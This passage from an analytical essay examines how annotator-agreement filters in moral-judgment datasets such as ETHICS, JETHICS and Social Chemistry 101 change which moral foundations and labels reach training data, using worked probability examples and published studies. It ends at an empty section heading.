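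A dataset builder also can't tell from this result how many scenarios would pass a filter. Two people can rank all 74 acts in the same order but draw the line between "wrong" and "not wrong" in different places. If one condemned every act and the other only the worst ten, their pairwise comparisons would still be identical. In an earlier study, 416 Americans aged 18 to 40 rated the vignettes one at a time, and conservatives did judge purity violations more harshly. Blumenau and Lauderdale attribute the difference to the survey design and to the earlier study's unrepresentative sample. The design may matter because single ratings can show differences in where people draw the line.

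The vignettes also exclude overtly political content and references to particular social groups. That was a sensible choice for a study of moral intuition, but it removed many of the cases on which the left and the right would probably disagree.

### From whole societies to individual raters

The agreement also extends well beyond two English-speaking countries, at least for everyday conduct. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (2025) reports a survey of 25,422 people in 90 societies. Participants rated, on a six-point scale, how appropriate each of 15 behaviours (such as crying, flirting and cursing) was in each of 10 situations (such as a funeral, a job interview and a bus). The order of the 150 combinations, from least to most appropriate, was similar nearly everywhere, and ratings varied far more between situations than between societies.

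People also agreed about what was objectionable in each case. Participants chose whether the main problem with a behaviour was that it was vulgar, inconsiderate or lacking in sense. Answers from the half of the societies that gave individualizing foundations more priority over binding ones were compared with answers from the other half, and the correlations were 0.96 for vulgarity, 0.92 for inconsiderateness and 0.88 for lacking sense. Both halves agreed, for example, that kissing in a job interview is vulgar and that laughing out loud in a library is inconsiderate.

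This is closer to agreement about categories than about verdicts, which did differ somewhat. Societies that put individualizing concerns first were more permissive overall, especially about vulgar behaviour, but stricter about behaviour that inconveniences others. People in Sweden can therefore judge a behaviour more harshly than people in Ethiopia, at the opposite end of the scale, even when everyone recognises it as inconsiderate.

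These norms are quite different from moral verdicts, since most people who think that kissing in a job interview is inappropriate would probably not call it immoral. The survey did not cover concerns about loyalty and authority, and more than half of the participants were students. To satisfy local ethics committees, the researchers also dropped the questions about kissing in Saudi Arabia and the questions about kissing and flirting in Kuwait, where the answers might have differed from those elsewhere.

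A society's average doesn't show how much its members disagree, which matters more for datasets because annotators are individuals. In *Research Report*, a study for Clearer Thinking, Over and Greenberg had 359 Americans each rate about 130 of 323 scenarios on a slider from 0 ("not at all immoral") to 5 ("extremely immoral"). For 77% of the scenarios, at least one person chose 0 and at least one chose 5.

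That figure is less dramatic than it sounds, because each scenario had about 144 raters and a single careless rating can stretch the range. If just 2% of all ratings were accidental zeros, about 95% of scenarios would have at least one. Over and Greenberg warn about misclicks and misread scales. A scenario with one stray zero among a hundred high ratings would also still pass a filter that requires a clear majority, so the full range of a scenario's ratings is a poor guide to whether it would be kept.

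Two of their scenarios make a better comparison. One is the dog story from 1993, with a single owner instead of a family. In the other, someone borrows money from a friend and promises to repay it within 30 days, knowing that it will realistically take 90. Both scenarios had an average rating of 3.3, but 26% of raters gave the dog story a 5 and 8% gave it a 0. Of the 130 people who rated the loan, 10 (8%) gave it a 5 and one gave it a 0. The next lowest rating was 1.2, so nearly everybody thought the borrower had done something at least slightly wrong. An agreement filter would probably keep the loan scenario and might well discard the dog story.

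Over and Greenberg also fitted a separate statistical model to each person's ratings to estimate which of 15 moral considerations predicted them. The dog story's average rating was 4.2 among the 45 people for whom both impurity and social taboos predicted ratings, and 1.5 among the 15 for whom neither did. The comparison is partly circular, because the estimates come from the same people's ratings, but it fits the explanation that the split came from different moral concerns rather than carelessness.

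### How people who all oppose harm reach opposite verdicts

People may disagree about eating a dog because some of them care about purity and others don't. Nearly everyone opposes harm, so disagreement about harm needs another explanation.

People disagree about particular cases partly because they hold different beliefs about what does harm. In Bhubaneswar, the Indian town where Shweder worked, people condemned widows who ate fish, while Americans saw the rule against it as an arbitrary custom. Haidt and colleagues recount that people in Bhubaneswar believed that fish stimulates a woman's sexual appetite, and that a widow who ate it would act on her urges and offend her dead husband's spirit. Americans would presumably agree that a woman shouldn't wrong her husband, but they didn't believe that eating fish would lead her to do so.

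The psychologist Kurt Gray and his colleagues base their account of morality, the theory of dyadic morality, on perceived harm. On this account, people compare an act with a mental template in which an agent intentionally damages a vulnerable victim, and the better the match, the more immoral the act seems. *Moral Disagreement across Politics is Explained by Different Assumptions*, by Womick, Goya-Tocchetto and colleagues including Gray, gives two extreme examples: a corporate chief executive burning a child alive, which matches the template closely, and a teething baby biting a champion fighter's calloused hand, which hardly matches it at all.

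According to SPSP's *Making Sense of Moral Disagreement*, people everywhere quickly condemn obvious harm such as murder, but their judgments of ambiguous harm vary more because they perceive it differently. If that is right, people agree about clear cases of harm but disagree about a large number of others.

Much of the evidence for the theory consists of ratings. Co-author Nicolas Restrepo Ochoa asked liberals and conservatives to rate how harmful and how immoral various violations were, including violations of loyalty, authority and purity. Perceived harm predicted perceived immorality very well for all the violations, even those that other researchers had designed to be harmless.

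A theory in which everyone uses the same template has to explain why liberals and conservatives still disagree. Womick and colleagues propose that they make different assumptions about who is especially vulnerable. They group the disputed victims into four clusters:

| Cluster | Examples | Who tends to see more vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| The environment | Coral reefs, rainforests | Liberals |
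| The othered | Undocumented immigrants, Muslims, transgender people | Liberals |
| The powerful | Corporate leaders, state troopers | Conservatives |
| The divine | God, Jesus, the Bible | Conservatives |

Immigration shows how the same principle can lead to opposite conclusions. Someone who sees migrants as people in danger at the border will think strict enforcement is cruel, while someone who sees them as a threat will think lax enforcement is cruel to the citizens who might suffer for it. Both want to protect the vulnerable and would score high on a care questionnaire, but they would give different labels to a scenario in which a border officer turns a family away. Abortion works similarly, since conservatives are more likely to think that a fetus in the first three months can be mistreated.

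The published version of the paper, *Liberals and Conservatives See Different Victims* (2026), reports twelve studies. Liberals generally divided the world into groups they saw as vulnerable and groups they saw as hardly vulnerable, while conservatives saw vulnerability as more evenly spread among individuals. The researchers also changed these assumptions experimentally, and people's moral evaluations changed as a result. A survey alone couldn't have ruled out the reverse order, in which people first oppose immigration and then come to see immigrants as tough.

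Daniela Goya-Tocchetto, one of the researchers, concludes in University at Buffalo's *Liberals and conservatives see different victims* (2026) that people's underlying values "aren't that different to begin with". That may go too far. According to an earlier manuscript of the paper, all the participants lived in the United States and most of the samples were not representative of the country. Evidence that assumptions about victims affect moral judgments also doesn't rule out other influences.

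### Is the harm a reason or a justification?

Psychologists who believe in several moral foundations reply that people may condemn an act because it disgusts them or breaks a rule they respect, and only then look for a victim. In that case, the strong link between harm and immorality would exist partly because judging an act immoral leads people to see harm in it.

Haidt and colleagues had already seen signs of this in 1993. One child who condemned the woman with the flag explained, hesitantly, that the rags might clog the drain. They also point to experiments in which people refused a glass of juice that had contained a cockroach, citing the health risk, and still refused after the experimenters told them that the cockroach was sterilised.

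The researchers tested this more systematically in their own interviews by setting aside every answer in which a person had named a possible victim or said that the act wouldn't bother them. Although the poorer adults in Philadelphia said that nobody was hurt in the remaining cases, they still wanted the actor stopped or punished 78% of the time, against 16% for the students.

Haidt and colleagues also checked whether people's judgments that an act was wrong everywhere more closely matched their naming a victim or their being bothered by the act. Among the students and the better-off Philadelphia children, who mostly tolerated the acts, naming a victim was the better match (66%, against 55% for being bothered). In the groups that mostly condemned the acts, being bothered was the better match (70%, against 56% for naming a victim). A harm-based account of morality may describe university students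 better than it describes their neighbours.

Gray's side answers that people perceive harm intuitively and in degrees. Someone who tells an interviewer that no one was hurt might still feel that the act does some damage, and might report it on a seven-point scale. Womick and colleagues say that perceived harm predicts moral judgment extremely well in every study that measured both on the same kind of scale.

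But such ratings may also reflect a general impression that an act is bad. Chakroff, Dungan and Young (2013), in *Harming Ourselves and Defiling Others*, had Americans rate how damaging, infuriating, disgusting and unnatural various acts were. They combined the first two ratings into a measure of harmfulness and the other two into a measure of impurity, which had a correlation of 0.76. If harmfulness and impurity are that closely related, we can't tell from a strong correlation between harm and wrongness whether people judge an act wrong because it seems harmful or because it seems impure.

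Thekla Morgenroth and colleagues studied the moral arguments people make about decriminalising sex work and about legal access to abortion. *New research shows people shift moral arguments to fit their stance* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) reports on their seven studies, which had 3,431 participants in the United States. When people explained their views on sex work in their own words, supporters of decriminalisation relied most on fairness and opponents stressed purity, but both sides often mentioned harm. When the researchers asked directly, both sides rated harm as very important to their position.

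Yet people's general concern about harm, as measured by the moral foundations questionnaire, did not predict which side they were on. Concern about fairness predicted support for both abortion and sex work, and concern about purity predicted opposition to both. The researchers concluded that people may overstate the role of harm in their thinking.

This finding is weaker evidence than it looks. A concern that everyone shares equally can't predict who takes which side, even if it drives them all. If supporters worry about harm to sex workers under criminalisation and opponents worry about harm to women whom the trade exploits, a general harm score won't tell them apart. Gray's theory would predict the same result.

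In the experiments, some participants read that decriminalising sex work increases harm, and others read that it reduces harm. Participants rated harm as highly important to their existing view when the claim supported it. When the claim contradicted their view, they gave harm less importance and put more weight on other concerns, such as fairness or purity. If their view had really been based on harm, they would probably have reconsidered it. They may have just disbelieved what they read, but that doesn't obviously explain why harm became less important to them.

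In the last two studies, both Democrats and Republicans judged arguments about harm to be the most convincing to use on political opponents. That would give people a reason to talk about harm whether or not it motivated their own views.

Neither account seems complete, because people clearly make some harm claims to justify a verdict they have already reached, while other harm claims clearly affect the verdict. An agreement filter removes a disputed scenario about sex work whether the annotators saw different victims or started from different feelings about purity and described them in terms of harm.

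### Agreed and disputed cases in every domain

How severely people judge an act depends more on the particular act than on which foundation it violates. In Blumenau and Lauderdale's model, the foundation averages account for 38% of the variation in severity among British respondents and 31% among Americans. The rest, roughly two thirds, is variation between acts that violate the same foundation.

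That variation is in how bad an act is, but how much people disagree probably varies within each foundation too. For each foundation, it is easy to think of cases that most people agree on and cases that they dispute. The examples below are illustrations, and several could go in more than one row.

| Foundation | Nearly everyone would agree | People would disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Care | Torturing a cat for fun | Eating meat, having an abortion |
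| Fairness | Cheating a blind customer out of his change | Preferring applicants from a disadvantaged group |
| Loyalty | Betraying a friend's secret for money | Reporting a brother to the police |
| Authority | Spitting at a teacher | Disobeying an order that seems unjust |
| Purity | Eating pizza off a corpse | Sex before marriage |

Political differences don't follow the boundaries between foundations neatly either. Chakroff and colleagues varied whether an act was harmful or impure and, separately, whether people did it to themselves or to someone else. Conservatives judged self-directed acts more harshly than liberals did, and the difference was smaller for acts directed at others. This political gap did not differ significantly between harmful and impure acts. So raters might divide politically over a care scenario in which someone deliberately injures himself, but not over a purity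 scenario in which someone contaminates another person.

The average score for a moral domain is a poor guide to which of its examples an agreement filter would keep. A dataset could have care scenarios mostly about abortion, meat and war, and loyalty scenarios mostly about people who betray their friends. The filter would then keep a larger share of the loyalty scenarios, even if every annotator rated care as more important than loyalty.

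## How does an agreement filter change the moral judgments a model is trained on?

An agreement filter selects scenarios by how raters voted, regardless of topic. If it removes more purity scenarios than harm scenarios, that is because raters disagreed more often about purity. Simple probability gives the size of the effect for a given amount of disagreement. It also shows that the choice of raters and the wording of the question can change the data more than the filter does.

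### How many examples survive a vote

Suppose that a share p of the rater pool would call an act wrong, that everyone else would call it not wrong, and that the builder picks five raters at random. All five answer "wrong" with probability p⁵. Exactly four do so with probability 5p⁴(1 − p), because any one of the five could be the dissenter. For "not wrong", the same expressions apply with p and 1 − p swapped. So a rule that keeps a scenario when at least four of five raters agree will keep it with probability

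p⁵ + 5p⁴(1 − p) + (1 − p)⁵ + 5(1 − p)⁴p.

A scenario's chance of passing the filter is close to 1 when nearly everyone in the pool agrees, and it falls to 0.375 when the pool splits evenly. If an evenly split scenario passes, its label depends on which five people happened to see it.

In a hypothetical example, 95% of the pool would condemn each of 1,000 harm scenarios, and 70% would condemn each of 1,000 purity scenarios. Ren and colleagues did find that annotators agreed less on the binding foundations, but those annotators were classifying texts rather than judging acts.

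| Rule for keeping a scenario | Harm scenarios kept | Purity scenarios kept | Purity's share of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
| At least four of five raters agree | 977 | 559 | 36% |
| All three of three raters agree | 858 | 370 | 30% |
| At least 95 of 100 voters agree | 616 | 0 | 0% |

The four-of-five rule removes nearly twenty times as many purity scenarios as harm scenarios, but purity still makes up more than a third of what is left. Contested scenarios can pass a small panel because a few people will often agree by chance. With a panel of 100, a scenario that 70% of people condemn has less than a one-in-a-billion chance of getting 95 matching votes.

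The filter also changes the mix of labels, in a direction the hypothesis doesn't predict. Without it, the builder would keep all 1,000 purity scenarios and label each by majority vote. About 163 would be labelled "not wrong" because three or more of their five raters came from the tolerant 30%. The four-of-five rule keeps 559 scenarios, and only 31 of them have that label. So although 70% of the pool condemned these acts, 94% of the remaining scenarios are labelled "wrong". A model trained on the filtered data would see fewer purity scenarios but learn a stricter view of them.

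Giving every purity scenario the same p was a simplification. Suppose instead that half of them are like eating pizza off a corpse, which 95% condemn, and the other half are like sex before marriage, which 45% condemn. The average is still 70%, but 682 purity scenarios survive instead of 559, and 489 of those come from the corpse half. Purity's share of the dataset only falls to 41%, but its content gets narrower, with much less about marriage. Harm would narrow in the same way if half the harm scenarios were about mercy killing.

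### What happens when the rater pool changes

A 70% condemnation rate could come from a pool in which everybody is a bit unsure, or from two groups with different moral views. For example, if devout raters condemn each purity scenario with probability 0.95 and secular raters with probability 0.45, an even mix of the two gives the 70% used above. The table applies the four-of-five rule to the same 1,000 purity scenarios with different mixes of the two groups.

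| Rater pool | Share who condemn | Kept | Labelled "wrong" | Labelled "not wrong" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All devout | 95% | 977 | 977 | 0 |
| Half devout, half secular | 70% | 559 | 528 | 31 |
| 20% devout, 80% secular | 55% | 387 | 256 | 131 |
| All secular | 45% | 387 | 131 | 256 |

If all the raters are devout, the filter treats purity exactly like harm. If 80% are secular, far fewer scenarios pass the filter, and about a third of those that pass are labelled "not wrong". Replacing the remaining devout raters with secular ones doesn't change how many scenarios pass, but most of them are then labelled "not wrong".

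If the secular raters were as confident as the devout ones and condemned these acts only 5% of the time, an all-secular pool would keep 977 purity scenarios and label nearly all of them "not wrong". Someone who checked for bias by counting the examples in each domain would find none.

These reversed labels come from the mix of raters and from turning five opinions into one label, not from the filter, which reduces their number. In the pool that is 80% secular, a plain majority vote would have labelled 407 scenarios "not wrong", compared with 131 after filtering.

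*The Moral Integrity Corpus* (Ziems, Yu and colleagues, 2022), a collection of moral rules about chatbot replies, shows how politically mixed one real pool of annotators was. About 25% of its 186 American workers said they leaned conservative, and those workers wrote 22% of the annotations. The workers' answers to a short moral foundations questionnaire showed the familiar difference between liberals and conservatives. Ziems and colleagues note that ETHICS and several other popular moral datasets don't include this kind of information about their annotators. We therefore can't tell which row of the table ETHICS is closest to.

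### Choosing raters who agree with the builder

Builders usually test people before hiring them as raters, and the test can change the pool more than the filter changes the data. For example, a builder might take applicants from the even mix of devout and secular raters, ask each one question about a purity violation that the builder considers harmless, and hire only those who answer "not wrong". This test admits 55% of the secular applicants and 5% of the devout ones, so the pool goes from 50% to 92% secular. The share of raters who condemn the purity scenarios falls from 70% to 49%.

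Because of one screening question, about 375 purity scenarios remain after the four-of-five rule instead of 559, and 198 of them are labelled "not wrong" instead of 31. The raters would then agree with the builder more often, which could look like an improvement in quality.

Builders of moral datasets mostly describe milder screening. Forbes, Hwang and colleagues (2020), in *Social Chemistry 101*, gave workers a paid quiz on the writing guidelines and read samples of their work. Workers who passed joined a trial group, where the researchers reviewed everything they wrote. Ziems and colleagues required six correct answers out of seven on the moral foundations and on what counts as a proper rule. Both teams tested whether people understood the task, and neither hired them for giving the right moral verdicts. In a manual review, though, a reviewer could still mistake an unfamiliar moral view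 for a misunderstanding.

### How disputed acts come out as acceptable

If raters are asked whether an act is *clearly* wrong, the dataset can label it "not wrong" even if most of them disapprove of it. A model trained on that label can learn that the act is acceptable.

Suppose that 40% of the pool consider an act clearly wrong, 30% consider it slightly wrong, and 30% have no objection. If the builder asks whether the act is wrong, 70% answer yes. Out of 1,000 such scenarios, the four-of-five rule keeps 528 as "wrong" and 31 as "not wrong", as before. If the builder asks whether the act is *clearly* wrong, only 40% answer yes, and the same rule keeps 87 as "clearly wrong" and 337 as "not clearly wrong". Those 337 get the same label as scenarios about buying bread, so a model trained on yes-or-no labels has no way to distinguish them.

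Hendrycks and colleagues defined the everyday-morality task in ETHICS as predicting whether the narrator clearly should not have acted as they did. If the workers who checked the labels applied the same standard, those who mildly disapproved of an act voted for "not clearly wrong". This may especially affect judgments about purity. In the 1993 interviews about the family that ate its dog, people could answer that an act was "a little wrong", which a yes-or-no question about clear wrongs doesn't allow.

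The problem is easy to avoid. Writers for JETHICS, a Japanese dataset modelled on ETHICS, were told to describe one act that is clearly wrong and another that is clearly *acceptable*. An act that most people find slightly objectionable fits neither description, so it should be left out of the data instead of becoming an example of good conduct.

Disagreement can affect the data in three ways, and the filter causes only the first. Purity scenarios can disappear, stay with the label that a tolerant majority gave them, or stay as "acceptable" because people thought they weren't bad enough.

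### ETHICS: what the raters removed and what nobody wrote

ETHICS is from 2020, and Hendrycks and colleagues used it to test models that are small by current standards, but it is still a useful case because they documented their four rules in detail.

| Part of ETHICS | What people judged | Rule for keeping an example |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday morality, short scenarios | Whether the narrator clearly did wrong | Four of five workers agree |
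| Everyday morality, Reddit posts | Whether the poster was in the wrong | At least 100 votes, 95% for one verdict |
| Justice | Whether a reason for special treatment, or a claim that someone deserves something, is reasonable | Four of five workers agree |
| Duties | Whether an excuse is reasonable, or whether a duty really goes with a role | Four of five workers agree |
| Virtues | Whether a character trait fits someone's behaviour | All three workers agree |
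| Well-being | Which of two situations is more pleasant | A majority of seven workers agree with every comparison in a set |

Annotators gave a verdict on an act only in the two everyday-morality rows. For justice, they counted an explanation as reasonable if they could easily imagine an ordinary reasonable person giving it, which is a question about other people. For virtues, they could agree that a man who shuts a lift door on someone is rude without saying how much rudeness matters.

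The Reddit rule is by far the strictest. In the worked example, a 95% threshold removed every purity scenario. The real effect was probably milder, because the example assumes that people vote independently. Hendrycks and colleagues counted upvotes on comments that gave a verdict, and people who upvote a comment have read it and can usually see how others rated it. Later votes therefore tend to follow earlier ones, so a post could reach 95% even if many readers had private doubts.

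The filter may have removed very few of the short scenarios, because writers were told to produce clear cases. If 98% of people would agree about a typical scenario, the four-of-five rule would keep about 996 out of 1,000. In that case, most of the selection happened when the writers chose what to write about. A writer asked for an act that strangers will call clearly wrong will probably think of theft or cruelty before premarital sex. The published counts include only the examples that survived the cleaning, so they don't show how many the raters rejected.

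The choice to include parts on justice and well-being also came before any vote. No part is about loyalty, authority or purity, although the duties part overlaps with authority because it includes commands and role obligations. A filter works within each part. Everyday morality, where most purity scenarios would appear, makes up only about a sixth of ETHICS. So even if the raters had removed every purity scenario, this would have changed the whole dataset much less than the choice of those five parts did.

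### Leaving out whole topics

Hendrycks and colleagues also left out some sexual and divisive topics, and a topic rule can remove purity content without anybody disagreeing about it.

Suppose that 600 of the 1,000 purity scenarios are about sex. This figure is also invented, but it is plausible because the purity scores in the 19-nation survey mostly reflected attitudes to chastity and virginity. A rule against sexual content leaves 400 purity scenarios and reduces purity's share of the data from 50% to 29%, a bigger drop than the four-of-five rule caused by itself. If the raters then vote on the remaining scenarios, about 224 purity scenarios survive and the share falls to 19%.

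Datasets often exclude sexual content. *Enhancing Ethical Explanations of Large Language Models through Iterative Symbolic Refinement* (2024) had annotators sort everyday wrongs by moral foundation and told them that the material contained nothing highly political or sexual. Counting how often purity came up in material like that would give too low a number. There are good reasons for such rules that have nothing to do with consensus, including sparing the annotators and keeping pornography out of a public dataset.

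The other excluded topics fit the hypothesis less well. Disputes about mercy killing and capital punishment are mainly about harm and what people deserve. Leaving them out removes the cases in which people who care about suffering disagree. The remaining harm scenarios have easy answers, and a model trained on them might learn to treat harm as simpler than it is.

### The scenarios that split people, and the check in India

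Hendrycks and colleagues kept some of the disputed material as a separate set of about 1,000 Reddit posts, on which each side got between 40% and 60% of the votes. They tested whether models could recognise these posts as contentious by comparing how uncertain the models were about them and about clear ones. A score of 50% means that a model's uncertainty doesn't help tell the two kinds apart, and 100% means that it separates them perfectly. Three models trained on the clear cases scored 56%, 58% and 69%.

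So these models were often about as confident on the posts that divided people as on the posts that didn't. This is what we would expect from training only on settled questions, where every label was effectively unanimous. But no comparison model was trained on the disputed posts as well, so the low scores might just reflect the limits of 2020 models.

The 93.9% match between Indian annotators and the original everyday-morality labels also needs careful interpretation, because it can hide a lot of disagreement among the annotators. Ten workers in India judged each short scenario, and Hendrycks and colleagues compared the majority judgment with the original label, breaking ties at random. If each worker had matched the original label only 75% of the time, independently of the others, the majority would still have matched it about 95% of the time.

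The true pattern is surely less even than that, with near unanimity on some scenarios and a real reversal on a few. Hendrycks and colleagues suspected that many of the mismatches came from American idioms and simple misunderstandings. The 93.9% figure describes majorities, so it doesn't establish that 94% of Indians, or even 94% of Indian Mechanical Turk workers, would give the same answers as Americans.

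### The same recipe in Japan

Takeshita and Rzepka (2025) followed the ETHICS method to build JETHICS, a dataset of about 78,000 examples in Japanese. Workers wrote and labelled the examples, and three or four other workers judged whether each label was right. The researchers followed the majority's judgment and excluded examples on which the judges split.

If "split" means a tie, the filter is very weak. Three people can't tie on a yes-or-no question, so with a panel of three it removes nothing. With a panel of four it removes only two-against-two results, which have probability 6p²(1 − p)². In the worked example, that would keep 986 harm scenarios and 735 purity scenarios, so purity would still make up 43% of the data. Two teams that both report removing disputed examples can therefore have used very different filters.

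Takeshita and Rzepka report how much their workers agreed in each part, using kappa (1 is perfect agreement).

| Part of JETHICS | Kappa | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Duties that go with a role | 0.78 | 4,940 |
| Impartial treatment | 0.78 | 5,260 |
| Everyday morality | 0.74 | 19,963 |
| Excuses for refusing a request | 0.61 | 3,008 |
| What people deserve | 0.61 | 5,276 |
| Virtues | 0.59 | 19,920 |
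| Well-being | 0.18 | 19,529 |

Agreement was by far the lowest on well-being, where workers had to pick the situation that would make a person happier. Takeshita and Rzepka say this is because well-being is highly subjective. Well-being is the part closest to the care foundation, although judging what makes someone happier is different from judging a harmful act. The part about duties attached to roles, which is closer to authority, had one of the highest agreement scores. This is the opposite of what we would expect if people agreed about suffering and disagreed about social roles.

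In the last column, everyday morality and well-being have almost the same number of examples, although their kappas were 0.74 and 0.18. The builders presumably aimed for around 20,000 examples in each large part. A builder who keeps collecting until each part reaches its target, or who uses a filter as mild as this one, can keep the balance between topics steady however much people disagree. The filter would then affect which well-being examples are included, but not how many.

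The Japanese workers agreed on different judgments from those one would expect of an American pool. In three of the dataset's examples, they judged it wrong to throw a stone into the offering box at a shrine or temple, to take a child to a public bath to practise the flutter kick, and to sing a children's cartoon song, alone, at the end of a tearful graduation ceremony. These judgments concern sanctity and respect for a group occasion far more than harm, and they passed the agreement filter because the workers shared the norms behind them. OpenAI's GPT-4o gave the wrong answer on the bath and the song.

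The instructions to the writers also had mixed effects. Writers were asked to avoid subjects that divide people politically or morally, such as abortion, the death penalty and euthanasia, and words that give the answer away, such as "poison", "punch", "kill", "steal" and "lie". Nearly all of those words are about harm or cheating, so the rule against them may have nudged writers towards subtler offences of other kinds.

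Takeshita and Rzepka themselves warn against reading too much into the labels. They point out that even if the agreement of a whole society settled what is right, the labels reflect the agreement of only three or four people.

### A filter whose effects somebody did measure

Builders rarely publish a dataset's composition before and after filtering, but *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports both. It tests how language models assign responsibility and blame, in English and Chinese. Two experts labelled each question, and the researchers dropped the 1,161 of 8,800 questions (13%) on which the two differed.

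The filter changed how often each judgment appeared more noticeably than it changed the mix of question types, which stayed broadly similar. This is the label effect from the worked example, seen in real data. However, the researchers did not sort the questions by moral foundation, and two experts who work with the same definitions of blame will probably disagree less than members of the public. The researchers also acknowledge that comparing totals before and after filtering can't recover the disagreements that the filter removed.

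### Social Chemistry 101 and a test that could be run

If the hypothesis is right, removing disputed examples from a moral dataset should lower the share of examples about loyalty, authority and purity. Social Chemistry 101 has the information needed to check this. Forbes and colleagues collected 104,000 everyday situations from two Reddit forums, an advice column and a set of short stories. Workers then wrote 292,000 rules of thumb about them, for example that it is rude to run a blender at five in the morning.

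For each rule, a worker marked which of the five foundations it involved, if any, and estimated what share of people would agree with it, from almost nobody, through around 50% ("controversial"), to nearly everybody. Forbes and colleagues kept the controversial rules and labelled them, so anyone can apply the filter afterwards and see which rules it removes.

Nobody seems to have published that comparison. Some indirect evidence suggests that the difference between foundations might be less clear than the hypothesis predicts. For *NLPositionality*, a study of whose views datasets reflect, Santy, Liang and colleagues (2023) picked 300 Social Chemistry rules marked "controversial" and balanced them across the foundations, with about 60 for each. So there are plenty of controversial rules about care and fairness too. It is still unknown whether they make up a smaller share of all care and fairness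 rules than controversial rules do for the other foundations.

A test on the full dataset would have a serious weakness because each agreement estimate is one person's guess about what other people think. Ziems and colleagues used a similar question for their rules about chatbots and found that human annotators' estimates had a correlation of only 0.17 with those already on record. With such unreliable guesses, filtering by expected agreement would be fairly close to deleting rules at random, and a real difference between the foundations could easily go undetected. Their workers also very rarely expected a rule to be controversial or unpopular. People who write moral rules for strangers mostly write rules they think everyone accepts, so this kind of filter would remove little.

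The guesses can also be wrong on average. Santy and colleagues had 612 volunteers from many countries judge the actions in those 300 controversial rules on a scale from "very bad" to "very good". Among volunteers from English-speaking countries, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.51 (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement). That is respectable for moral judgments, and higher than it should have been if the rules had split people evenly. A filter based on expected controversy would have discarded a lot of material on which these people largely agreed.

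The volunteers' ratings also help show whose agreement a filter would preserve. The dataset's own labels for these actions correlated at 0.76 with the average ratings from English-speaking countries, 0.54 with those from African and Islamic countries, and 0.45 with those from Latin America. Some of that gap is probably due to noise, because English-speaking countries supplied about 28 ratings per rule and African and Islamic countries about one, and a single rating is too noisy to correlate strongly with anything. But the Baltic countries supplied only 140 ratings in total, and the correlation there was still 0.73, so small samples are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

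A better test would use the rules that several people rated. *Annotation Imputation to Individualize Predictions* (Lowmanstone, Wan and colleagues, 2023) describes two such subsets, one of 400 rules with 50 ratings each and one of 8,007 rules with five ratings each. With the larger subset, a researcher could assign each rule to a foundation, keep the rules on which at least four of the five raters gave the same answer, and compare each foundation's share before and after filtering.

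Even then, the raters would be agreeing about how popular a rule is. If four out of five agreed that a rule about abortion is controversial, the rule would pass the filter. The researcher would have to remove such rules separately, and still wouldn't know what the five raters thought of abortion. The dataset's moral judgments don't show this either, because Forbes and colleagues asked workers to copy the judgment expressed in the rule instead of giving their own.

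Expected agreement may also depend on who is guessing. When Forbes and colleagues analysed the 400 rules with 50 ratings, women, city dwellers and people in states that vote Democratic expected slightly more agreement than others did. Raters who feel that the people around them share their values would pass more rules through this kind of filter than raters who feel outnumbered.

### Delphi's mixture of sources

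The best-known model trained on several of these datasets together is Delphi, which Liwei Jiang and colleagues trained in 2021 to give short verdicts, such as "it's bad", on acts that people describe. According to Ziems and colleagues, its training data combined ETHICS, Social Chemistry 101, Moral Stories (short narratives about people who follow or break a norm), Scruples (judgments of real-life anecdotes) and the Social Bias Inference Corpus (statements annotated for the prejudices they imply).

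The agreement filter from ETHICS applied to only one of Delphi's five sources. Social Chemistry 101 contributed rules that its annotators had marked as controversial. Another source is a corpus about prejudice, so it is bound to contain many examples of harm and unfair treatment, whatever its annotators agreed on.

The sources also overlap. ETHICS took its long scenarios from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Forbes and colleagues took 30,000 of their situations from the same forum, using titles already collected for Scruples. Posters ask about weddings, flatmates and money much more often than about blasphemy or desertion. If Delphi performed well on questions about fairness between friends but poorly on questions about sacred things, reliance on this forum would explain the difference at least as well as any filter.

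## Do annotators agree less about loyalty, authority and purity?

The worked examples of the agreement filter were based on the assumption that raters disagree more about purity than about harm. Text datasets labelled by moral foundation offer some evidence for this, but only for agreement about which foundation a text involves. When people rate how harmful or offensive something is, care is one of the concerns that divide them.

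### Labelling tweets by foundation

For *Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus*, Hoover, Portillo-Wightman and colleagues (2020) collected tweets on seven topics they expected to be morally charged, including Black Lives Matter, #MeToo and Hurricane Sandy. Moral language is rare even in tweets on such topics, so they used software to select the tweets whose wording was closest to each foundation's vocabulary. The virtue and vice labels available to annotators were care and harm, fairness and cheating, loyalty and betrayal, authority and subversion, and purity and degradation.

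Ren and colleagues measured agreement on these labels with Krippendorff's alpha. Agreement was low to moderate for all five foundations, and noticeably lower for authority, loyalty and purity than for care and fairness.

They also tested whether the disagreement followed a pattern. One language model learned to predict a single label for each tweet, whoever the annotator was. Another also learned how each annotator tends to read tweets, so it could predict that one annotator would see harm in a tweet where another would see nothing moral. If annotators disagreed at random, knowing who was labelling a tweet wouldn't improve the predictions.

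The table shows F1 scores, which run from 0 to 100. A model scores higher when it finds more of the tweets that an annotator marked and flags fewer others. Each figure is the average of the scores for the virtue and the vice. The "simple" model learned only how readily each annotator uses each label, while the "full" model also learned how each annotator responds to different content.

| Foundation | F1 without annotator information | Gain from the simple model | Gain from the full model |
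|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 55.7 | 3.8 | 10.4 |
| Fairness | 58.6 | 1.8 | 6.8 |
| Loyalty | 46.2 | 3.3 | 11.4 |
| Authority | 39.5 | 10.4 | 19.9 |
| Purity | 36.7 | 9.4 | 24.3 |

The published summary gives a gain of 19.3 for purity, which seems to come from a subtraction error. The score for degradation rose from 39.8 to 61.9, a gain of 22.1, but the summary gives 12.1.

Ren and colleagues see the split between individualizing and binding foundations in these gains. Authority and purity fit that split, but loyalty gained only one point more than care. Loyalty also started from a lower score, so it had more room to improve. As a share of the distance to a perfect score, loyalty gained about 21% and care 23%, compared with 33% for authority and 38% for purity.

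The gains show that much of the disagreement is predictable, but not that it comes from moral differences. About half of the gain for authority came from the simple model. Some annotators use the authority label more readily than others, perhaps because they count any mention of the police. The model did about as well when the researchers replaced the learned tendencies with a count of how often each annotator had used each label.

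The annotators also worked on different topics, and some pairs never labelled the same tweet. An annotator's identity therefore gives the model some information about the topic, which might explain a little of the improvement.

### Rare labels lower the agreement score

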